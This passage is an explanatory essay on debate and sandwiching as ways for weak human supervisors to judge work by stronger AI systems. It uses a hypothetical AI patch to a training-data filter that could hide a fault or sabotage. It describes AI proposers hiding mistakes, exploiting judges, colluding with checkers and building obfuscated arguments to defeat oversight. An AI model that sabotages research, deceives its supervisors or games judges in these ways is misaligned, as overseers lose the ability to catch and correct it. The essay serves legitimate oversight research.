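# Debate and sandwiching: how a weak human supervisor can judge a change proposed by a stronger AI

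## What it means for a weak supervisor to judge a strong AI's change

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisors. One proposed method is debate, in which two AIs argue about a question or a proposed action and a judge, usually a person, decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. Sandwiching is a way of testing such methods. Researchers choose a model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than experts, have the non-experts supervise it, and then ask the experts how well the supervision went. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed Ajeya Cotra's 2021 sketch of sandwiching into a research programme.

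In 2022 this was mostly preparation for systems that did not exist yet. By September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, "leads" means that Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a human mainly reviews and approves. Claude also writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the company says nobody keeps a complete mental model of that code, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports. Approval has become a large and slow part of the human job. In a Harvard study of AI-assisted programming, described in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average review of a code change went from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

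### A patch to the data filter

Suppose an AI at a company that trains language models submits a 2,000-line patch, a set of edits to existing code, for the filter that removes documents from the next model's training data. The AI says the patch makes the filter faster and changes nothing else. The supervisor is a competent programmer who did not write the filter and could not have written the patch, and who has one free afternoon to decide whether to accept or reject it.

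Real filters of this kind are fairly simple in outline. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes one with two stages. A blocklist flags documents that contain suspect terms, and a classifier, a neural network that sorts texts, then clears or removes each flagged document. The researchers used both stages in the late phase of training, where the filter removed 4.96% of documents.

The classifier is the obvious part to speed up, since running a neural network takes far more computation than searching for words. Suppose the patch stores the classifier's verdicts so that it doesn't read the same document twice, and identifies repeated documents by their first 500 characters. Many pages on one website open with the same menu and legal notice, so once the classifier has cleared one of them, the patched filter lets the rest through without checking them. The fault is in a single line and could be a mistake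 or sabotage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worry about sabotage in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, where an AI research agent inside an AI company undermines the company's own research. The supervisor has the same problem either way. The fault would also be hard to spot in the totals. If the patch let through one in every hundred documents that the filter should remove, the share removed would fall from 4.96% to about 4.91%.

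### Why passing tests and a good explanation do not settle it

The supervisor can run the tests, which are small programs that feed the code chosen inputs and check the outputs. But tests cover only the inputs their writer thought of, and the AI often writes the tests for its own patches. A dozen short sample documents, each with a different opening, would all pass.

There is some evidence for this worry. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied patches that AI coding agents had submitted to public software projects as performance improvements. They re-ran 30 patches that the projects had accepted and generated new tests for the changed lines. In 14 of the 30, the patch changed the program's behavior in a way its description didn't mention, on inputs the original tests didn't cover. One of these patches affected a rate limiter, a component that holds back clients who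 send too many requests. After the patch, a held-back client could get through once more than 1,024 clients were active. This is similar to the fault in the filter, because the component works on small cases but can fail on the larger ones it is meant to handle. The study shows that the filter example is plausible, but 14 in 30 is not an estimate of how common the problem is, because Qi and colleagues chose patches that came with a test change and that they could feasibly run.

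Many tests also check very little. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2% of 86,156 changes to test files by AI agents. Banik sorted the tests by the form of their code, and a test with no explicit check can still catch a program that crashes, but the patched filter does not crash.

The supervisor can also read the AI's explanation. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions of their patches generally agree in meaning with the edits. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), Gong, Pinna and colleagues found a clear mismatch in only 406 of 23,247 cases, or 1.7%. They scored each description on whether it was long enough for the size of the change, whether the patch touched the kinds of file it mentioned, and whether its wording suited the type of task. "Stores the classifier's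 verdicts to avoid repeated work" is true and would do well on all three, but it omits the consequence that matters. The 1.7% and the 14 in 30 can both be right, because Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with edits, while Qi and colleagues compared descriptions with what the edited program did when it ran.

Asking the AI for a longer explanation is of limited help, because the AI has no reason to mention a fault it introduced by mistake and has a reason to hide one it introduced on purpose. Models have hidden mistakes in practice. Scripps News lists such cases, along with one fabricated citation, among six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026.

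Several engineers could judge this particular patch if given two weeks, but that approach will stop working as AI systems get stronger. Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks that people can do themselves, tasks that they can only judge, such as a robot's backflip, and tasks where the result may contain a flaw too subtle for any unaided person to notice. The patch is a borderline case of the third kind, and a research plan from a much stronger system could be a clear one.

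### Proposer, critic and judge

In this field, the proposer is the AI that submits and defends the patch. The proposed change is the patch and the claim that it is correct and safe. The judge is the supervisor, though experimenters often give this role to a smaller AI model because people are slow and expensive. The critic is another AI that looks for flaws in the proposed change and shows them to the judge. It is usually as strong as the proposer and often a second copy of it.

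In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions, but no critic argues against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in this position. For example, a programmer who questions an AI about the AI's own patch is running a consultancy. Researchers use consultancy as the standard comparison for debate, and the result depends on how they set it up. Many experimenters tell the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that this can make consultancy look artificially weak, since the consultant has to defend answers it would never have chosen. They prefer "open" consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer.

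In the original form of debate, two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. A more natural format for a patch has a single proposal, which the proposer defends and the critic responds to. Elasky and colleagues use such a format and allow the critic to agree with the proposer.

Suppose the critic claims that the patch to the filter will let documents through unread, and points to the line with the 500 characters. The proposer answers that old verdicts cannot do any harm because the program clears its stored verdicts after every batch of documents. The critic replies that a batch often contains hundreds of pages from one site, and supplies two pages with the same opening, one harmless and one that the filter should remove. The judge runs the filter on the pair and sees both come through. The judge can reach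 this verdict without reading the remaining 1,990 or so lines of the patch. Irving and colleagues allowed for answers too large to show in full by letting the debaters reveal small parts of them, but they noted that this works only if the revealed parts cannot be lies. With code, the judge can check the revealed parts by opening the file.

The hope behind debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support this with a proof about idealised debaters, which leaves open how real models and tired programmers behave. The filter debate ended well partly because the critic had something to show. If the critic had found nothing, that would have been good evidence for the patch only if the critic was good at searching. Bowman's (2023) talk on the method, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, suggests a strict rule for such cases, which is that a judge without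 a fully satisfactory reason for either side should stay at 50-50. This rule delays some good patches but reduces the number of confident mistakes.

### Help with one decision, or a reward over many

So far the debate has informed a single decision about a patch and left the models unchanged, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AIs. The models debate many questions, each verdict becomes a reward, and training shifts the models towards whatever won. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reward the proposer with *r*, the fraction of the judge's votes it won, and the critic with 1 − *r*. People need not judge every round, because a model that predicts their verdicts can judge most of them. After training, the company can even skip the debate and use the proposer's answer directly. If the training has worked, the proposer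 no longer writes the 500-character shortcut, because a critic kept catching such shortcuts during training.

The judge's errors do more damage in training than in reviewing individual patches. A supervisor who gets one patch in ten wrong during review will let some bad patches through, but the damage ends there. In training, the models in effect search for whatever the judge rewards. If the judge tends to trust patches that come with an impressive table of timings, the proposer learns to produce impressive tables. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors is called judge hacking. A critic can do it too, by raising long, alarming objections to good patches. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) connects judge hacking to the prior beliefs and biases of human judges.

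The kind of error the judge makes also matters. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. For a single patch, the consequences are more ordinary, since accepting a bad patch could contaminate a training run and rejecting a good one would leave the filter slower.

So evidence about one use transfers only partly to the other. Most experiments measure how accurate judges are when the debaters have had no debate training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) openly treat such results as a proxy in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, because the theory predicts accurate supervision only after the debaters have finished training against the judge.

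### How to test a method when nobody can mark the answers

For the proposals that matter most, nobody will be able to check afterwards whether the judge was right. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using tasks that experts can still check. In the filter example, researchers might give a set of patches to programmers who know nothing about data filtering, let them use an AI critic, and forbid all help from specialists. The engineers who built the filter would check each verdict only at the end. A sandwiching experiment can therefore test debate, and Bowman and colleagues say the design suits any technique for scalable oversight, even just chatting with the model. In practice, many researchers replace the experts with questions whose answers are already known, and Kenton and colleagues also replace the non-experts with weaker models.

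Any such experiment needs a gap between the judge and the AIs, either in information or in capability. In a hidden-information gap, the debaters know something the judge does not. For example, they read a long story, and the judge must answer questions about it using only the passages they quote. This gap is easy to set up, the experimenter knows precisely what the judge lacks, and software can confirm that the quotations are genuine. A capability gap exists when the judge can see everything the debaters see but still cannot work out the answer as well as they can. This gap is harder to measure. Carro and colleagues infer it from the models' rankings on standard benchmarks, and acknowledge that this measure is limited.

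Kenton and colleagues argue that the long-run gap between people and superhuman AI will include reasoning, creativity and knowledge, so we cannot learn enough from experiments that only hide a text from the judge. A long enough debate also closes a gap in information, while it does not close a gap in skill in the same way. Bowman observes that the debaters eventually quote the entire story, and the judge can then read it and ignore the argument.

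The patch involves both an information gap and a capability gap, even though the supervisor may open any file. With one afternoon for 2,000 lines, the supervisor is in much the same position towards most of them as a judge who has never been allowed to see them. A critic who points to the right line therefore helps in the same way as a debater who quotes the right sentence. The capability gap remains if the supervisor looks at the line and still can't see why it is wrong. Success in debates over hidden texts is good evidence that a critic can direct the supervisor to the right line, but much weaker evidence that the supervisor will understand the error.

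### Four conditions for trusting the verdict

Whether the supervisor should rely on a debate's outcome depends on four conditions. The condition about training matters only when the verdicts are used as rewards.

1. The critic can find the flaw. Elasky and colleagues give this a measurable form: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It is tempting to assume that a critic as strong as the proposer will manage this, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) stresses that the existence of a winning strategy does not mean that a debater can find it. Two copies of one model may well overlook the same line. Worse, the proposer may offer an obfuscated argument, one with an error that neither debater can locate at reasonable cost.

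2. The judge can check what the critic shows. Two web pages and a quick run of the filter make this easy. Now imagine that the patch had instead nudged the classifier's scores, so that slightly more borderline documents passed. The critic might have nothing to offer but a statistical argument about millions of documents. Bowman admits that the approach is stuck when the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, and worries about blind spots that no amount of practice removes. The judge also has to do the checking. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges who treat the critic's statement as a claim to verify from judges who merely summarise it as testimony.

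3. Training rewards truth more than persuasion. Over many rounds, it must pay better to be right than to sound right to this particular judge, and that must hold for the critic as much as for the proposer.

4. The result survives a wider gap. Experimenters can use only the models and judges they have, while the method is meant for stronger systems. A stronger proposer can make subtler mistakes, and a stronger critic can catch more of them. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models became better critics while also producing answers that were harder to criticise. It is not obvious which effect wins, and a human judge does not improve along with either of them.

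## The 2018 debate proposal and its proof

The debate game that Irving and colleagues propose allows the two AIs to give the same answer to the question and sets a maximum length for the exchange. The judge picks a winner by following an instruction, such as to choose the AI that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each AI tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, recommending a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Because the judge could feel sure at any of these points and be wrong, the debate continues, however confident the judge is, until one AI resigns because it has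 nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

The two AIs follow a single line of objection and reply rather than surveying all the arguments about beaches and February weather. An AI that abandons its line, as Alice would if she suddenly proposed Hawaii, has admitted defeat and should lose. All the possible arguments about a question form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If both sides choose their best move at every fork, the end of that path gives the same answer as the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the right first move depends on every possible continuation, but a novice can watch two very strong players finish one game and count the score.

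### Narrowing the dispute about the patch

In the data filter example, the proposer claims that 2,000 lines of edits make the filter faster and change nothing else. The critic replies that the 140 lines that store the classifier's verdicts change which documents the filter removes. After that, the critic can no longer win by objecting to the other 1,860 lines. The proposer says that the 140 lines reuse a verdict only when the filter meets the same document again. The critic says that a twelve-line function that compares documents sometimes mistakes two different ones for the same one. The proposer answers that the function compares fingerprints, short codes computed from each document's text, and that different documents almost never share one. The critic then points to the line that computes the fingerprint from only the first 500 characters. The judge reads that line, and the proposer has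 no further reply.

If the patch had been sound, the critic would have had to claim that a specific line was faulty, and would have lost when the judge checked that line. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this process as zooming in on a claim that is easy to verify, and compares it to "factored cognition", in which a person splits a hard task into manageable parts.

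When a dispute concerns a total, no single line or document refutes the claim. Irving and colleagues show how to narrow these disputes too, using the task of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must also give a count for each half, say four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge checks only that four and three make seven. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks the upper one. Alice then claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 9 to 12. She claims one prime in 9 and 10 and one in 11 and 12, and Bob picks 9 and 10. Alice now has to say which of the two is prime. She chooses 9, and the judge shows that 9 is not prime by dividing it by three. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a count over a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

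This method helps with a different faulty patch, which shifts the classifier's scores so that slightly more borderline documents pass. The critic's only evidence against that patch seemed to be statistics about millions of documents. Suppose the proposer claims that the patched filter removes 49.6 million of a billion documents, when the true figure is 49.1 million. About 30 rounds of halving lead to a single document about which the proposer has made a false claim, and the judge can check that claim by running the filter on the document. But both AIs need to know the correct count for every group of documents they discuss, and the obvious way to get those counts is to run the filter on all billion documents.

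### The theorem

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of "feasible". Irving and colleagues represent the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, H, that reads a statement and returns true or false.

Working alone, such a judge can decide only the problems in P, which are those that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. With a single adviser, the judge can decide the problems in NP. Whenever the answer to an NP problem is yes, some proof of it can be checked in polynomial time, however hard that proof is to find. Sudoku, on grids of any size, is an example. Wei also uses it in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, pointing out that filling in the grid takes many attempts but checking a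 finished one is trivial.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, no matter how long it takes. It contains NP, because a computer can try every possible proof one after another and reuse the same memory. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes the question of who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. A winning strategy for Go is not a short proof, because it has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do.

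The theorem is that debate reaches all of PSPACE. For any problem in the class, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the correct answer. The proof is short because it relies on a textbook result, which is that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a question of this form:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

The question is whether there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂, and so on, for which H is true. Alice argues for yes and chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, while Bob argues for no and chooses x₁, x₃ and so on. The debater who is right can always win, whatever values the other chooses. The judge computes H once, at the end. With a fixed number of turns, debate can only solve problems in a series of classes between NP and PSPACE.

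The patch shows why an opponent helps the judge. An adviser can give a short proof that the patch changes a verdict by presenting a few documents that the old and new filters treat differently. But the claim that it changes no verdict covers every possible set of documents, and an adviser alone will usually have no short proof of it. If an opponent would certainly produce a counterexample if one existed, and produces none, the judge can conclude that the patch changes no verdict.

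### What the proof takes for granted

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, and it depends on ideal players. One idealization is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Alice may need because defending a true answer can require counting an astronomical number of primes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes this assumption for the honest side. In its version, the debater with the right answer has a strategy that runs within a set time limit and wins with at least a fixed probability, whatever the opponent does. Limits on computing power also make obfuscated arguments possible, since an unlimited debater could always find the error.

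The judge must also be reliable at the last step. Irving and colleagues test this on an imagined proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The dispute narrows to one inference, that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. They also worry about debates of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time.

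The theorem also assumes optimal play, which no real system achieves. It does not establish whether nearly optimal play is honest, which is what matters in practice. Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Both AIs learn to be honest and lose the skill of exposing lies, then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. The two AIs also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using two copies of one model meets this requirement.

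Randomness creates a less obvious limit, which matters for training steps and research plans. The halving method also works for a long simulation, where Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until one step remains. But if every step includes some randomness, a dishonest Alice can choose the random part so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. Forecasting what a new training step will do to a model is probably closer to this than to counting primes.

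### The experiment with digits

The 2018 paper includes one small experiment, using pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Two debaters see the picture and the judge does not. One debater announces the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They then take turns revealing single pixels to support their answers, four or six in total. They can choose which pixels to reveal but cannot misreport them. The judge is a neural network that Irving and colleagues trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debater whose digit gets the higher score from this network wins. The debaters needed no training because a search program with full access to the judge chose their moves. It explored 10,000 continuations before each move, so the debaters played close to optimally.

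| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's wins when the liar can change digit | Honest side's wins when the liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The committed liar had nine attempts at each picture, one for each wrong digit, and Irving and colleagues counted a win if any attempt succeeded. Even so, the liar won much less often when it had to commit. This fits the rule in the holiday example that an AI loses if it switches arguments.

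Most of the lies that fooled the judge were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so the honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. A critic would have the same handicap if it could quote lines from a patch but could not point out that a safety check was missing.

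The improvement from 59.4% to 88.9% is impressive but somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. The baseline is random pixels, so the comparison combines the benefit of well-chosen pixels with the benefit of having an opponent. An honest adviser choosing every pixel might do better, although the judge could not know that the adviser was honest. The debaters' only advantage was information the judge lacked, so the experiment did not test whether a judge can follow reasoning better than its own.

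Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with a photograph of a cat or a dog. The players argue in ordinary language, and each can reveal only one pixel. Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they continue until they disagree about a single pixel. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it informally and give no figures.

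### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem lets the judge read a transcript of polynomial length, which could still be far more than a supervisor has time to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much the judge must read, however much the debaters write. Its "debate query complexity" is the smallest number of bits the judge must look at, in the input and in everything the debaters write, to be sure of answering a yes-or-no question correctly.

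The proof's main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to one place where it goes wrong. Suppose the computation is a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. (An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1.) Alice claims that the circuit's output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob claims that the output is 1 and gives the number of a gate he says is wrong. The judge looks up only three bits, the gate's value and its two inputs. If the value does not follow from the inputs, Bob wins. If it does, Alice wins, unless Bob has pointed to the output gate and Alice wrote a 1 there. Alice cannot hide a false output by spreading the error across many gates, because if the circuit's inputs are right and its output is wrong, at least one gate must have a value that does not follow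 from its inputs.

Identifying one gate among s takes log₂(s) bits, so the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. That limit is 23 bits for a circuit with 2²⁰ gates (slightly over a million) and 33 bits for one with 2³⁰ gates (over a billion).

The same trick works on the judge. Alice can write out every step that the judge of an ordinary debate would have taken, and Bob can point to the wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits, for an input of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice that depends only on the length of the input. So if debate can settle a problem efficiently, it can do so with the judge reading very little. They give a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. This is the minimum, since they also show that any question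 that depends on every bit of the input needs at least log₂(n). If the original judge's work took n³ gates, the bound would be about 63 bits.

In the filter example, the proposer could write out every step of the filter's run on two disputed web pages, and the supervisor would need to examine only the step that the critic names. This is encouraging, but the result still assumes unlimited debaters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the bound holds without them. They also leave open whether debates between real language models behave this way. The question must also be precise enough to write as a circuit. "Does the patched filter remove this page?" meets that requirement, but "Is this patch safe?" does not until someone defines "safe".

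### Is checking easier than doing?

When the judges are people, debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim is closely related to a broader belief that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, applies this belief to code in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are poor at finding all the bugs in a large program, but they can much more easily decide whether a possible bug is real once a second model points to it. Some scientists already expect to work this way. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo predicts that, at least until next year, AI will do much or most of the solving and people will verify and explain.

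Proving the conjecture that P ≠ NP would do little to support the belief, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this objection and offers a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The conjecture is also still open. In November 2026 an Anthropic model produced a proof of its algebraic counterpart, which passed automated checks in the proof-checking language Lean, but, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, this did not settle P versus NP.

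Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, argues mainly from experience. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and testing a quantum computer is much easier than building it. He grants that security is harder, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to watch everywhere. But if AIs help with the search, people mostly need to confirm reports of flaws, which is usually easy. Christiano looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that a layperson could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

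Wentworth thinks the problem starts earlier, because people don't know what to pay attention to. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth expects that careful research into almost any household item, such as a keyboard, chair or refrigerator, would reveal a flaw that was well worth paying to avoid. The buyer didn't notice it, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. A badly placed screen, for example, gives people a sore neck long before they work out why. Wentworth expects alignment research by AIs to have similar flaws, because the people who delegate it don't understand what they want.

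A critic would help with the screen, since it is easy to check that a screen is too low once someone has pointed it out. A commenter on the essay reasonably objects that Christiano claims only that checking is easier than doing, and hidden flaws in refrigerators show at most that checking is hard. Wentworth answers a similar complaint by arguing that one property is enough to block delegation if our survival depends on it and we can't verify it.

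Much of the disagreement is about how reliable the checking has to be. Wentworth says that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that if missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful probability of catching fraud. His reply seems right for debate as a training method, where lying stops being a good strategy once lies lose often enough. It is less reassuring for a single patch that could contaminate a training run, because the supervisor needs to know that no faults remain, and confirming several faults does not establish that.

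Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people could judge the work of a much more intelligent AI at all. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. The design is correct, but the person can't see why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physics that nobody knew then. Yudkowsky argues that if people can fully work out the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. Human raters also make systematic errors, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings learns the errors too. Irving and colleagues partly concede the point about physics, since they accept that a debater may need a kind of reasoning that it cannot convince the judge is sound.

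Yudkowsky also argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs could cooperate when people set them to check each other. An AI that designs a dangerous machine could promise the AI checking it half of the gains. A zero-sum reward makes such a deal pointless for AIs that care only about the reward, but training may produce AIs that care about something else.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's view of verification is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He agrees that in a short evaluation it is easier to fool people than to do good work, but expects this to reverse quickly as evaluations get longer and include well-informed critics. Wentworth responds that only a minuscule fraction of the ten-page research proposals that would impress a reader are good, so an AI that searches for impressive proposals will almost always find a bad one. Christiano points out that this would apply equally to human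 researchers. One reply is that people may make honest mistakes in their proposals, but they rarely select proposals for looking sound while being unsound.

Christiano has asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is really hard to confirm after someone reports it. Wentworth answers that we would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, and cites unreliable juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell which lawyer is right. Christiano notes that a person who reports a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system. The test of a research plan, however, may come much too late. A comment under Wentworth's essay lists zeppelins, supersonic transport and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas whose problems became clear only after people had developed them and put them on the market.

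## Arguments too large to refute, and the protocols that answer them

The critic in the prime-counting debate always knows which half of the range contains the mistake. When researchers staged debates between people, the honest player often didn't know where the mistake was, even when sure that the other side's conclusion was false.

### Physics debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which people played both debaters and the judge. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one by any available means. The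 team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

The early debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could often win through evasion, for example by ignoring a question, pretending not to understand it, or asking a new one to take control of the conversation. The team responded with a stricter format, in which debaters listed separate claims and each round dealt with one disputed claim.

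Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In a puzzle about an iceberg containing air, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice and air together, whose displacement does not change, or the ice alone, whose displacement increases without making the water spill. When the honest debater attacked either step, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made it true.

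The team's remedy was to let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know which step is now under attack, so it cannot adjust its answer to protect that step. The dishonest side must either stick to one meaning, which makes one of its steps false, or contradict itself in front of the judge. In debates between humans, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part can stand in for the copy.

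Cross-examination did not help with arguments that were clear and consistent but had an error nobody could find. Barnes encountered one while arguing both sides of a puzzle about two pipes squirting water. She was confident that the water must travel equally far from both, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe squirts further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the error.

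### What makes an argument obfuscated

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) calls this the obfuscated argument problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps of the argument are bad. There are only a few bad steps, and the argument is too large for a random search to find them. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

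They also give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Bob knows that one is false but can only guess which. Alice can defend each claim the same way, with a new statement each time. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom, exactly one of them false, so if Bob guesses at every fork, he will reach it one time in 1,024.

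The same thing can happen in the dispute about how many documents the patched data filter removes. The proposer's total was half a million too high, and 30 rounds of halving exposed the lie only because both AIs knew the correct count for every group. Suppose they have only rough estimates for large groups. The proposer can then spread the extra half million evenly, so that both halves look slightly too high and the critic has to choose between them at random. After 30 random choices, the proposer's claim about the last document is false only about one time in 2,000.

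The judge has no good rule for such cases. If the judge sides with a critic who claims there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest critic can defeat any long, sound argument by claiming the same. If the judge insists that the critic locate the error, the obfuscated argument wins. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two had about 30 claims each with less than half the argument written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

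A commenter under the post suggested debating whether the argument looks suspicious. Someone replied that an expert may be suspicious only because similar approaches have turned out messy before, which is hard to prove to a layperson. I think the main difficulty is that people can know things from experience that they cannot turn into a short argument.

The evidence consists of worked examples by a small group of skilled players. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and AI debaters could be better or worse than people at hiding flaws and at finding them.

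### Writing out the whole argument

One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is to make Alice write out every step, as in the circuit example, so that Bob can name a single step for the judge to check. In the logic example, Alice would have to give a complete argument for A or for "A implies F", and Bob would see every gap. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less.

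People do not always agree about whether a step is sound, so the paper includes a version with probabilities. For example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and gives Alice a plan that excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. For each study, Alice states how likely a human rater is to see such a flaw. If she says 3/4 for one study and Bob objects, human raters look at only that study. Alice wins if the share who see such a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

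The guarantee covers the worst case, meaning every individual question, and the honest side has the advantage even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, which means it is a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does.

This guarantee has two conditions. The first is that small changes in the raters' opinions must not change the conclusion much. The number K measures this sensitivity. If no rater's probability moves by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer moves by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. The published protocol calls for 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers about the disputed step, which is millions even when K is 1. Those constants come from a proof, and a practical version would have to use far fewer answers.

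The second condition is more restrictive. The full argument must be short enough for one AI to write and the other to read, and a patient human must be able to check it in principle. For code, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the proposer would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Barnes and Christiano had already considered writing out the whole argument, and remarked that with enough computing power to do so, one could skip the debate, train a model to imitate a human, and have it check every step.

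### Letting the critic be unsure
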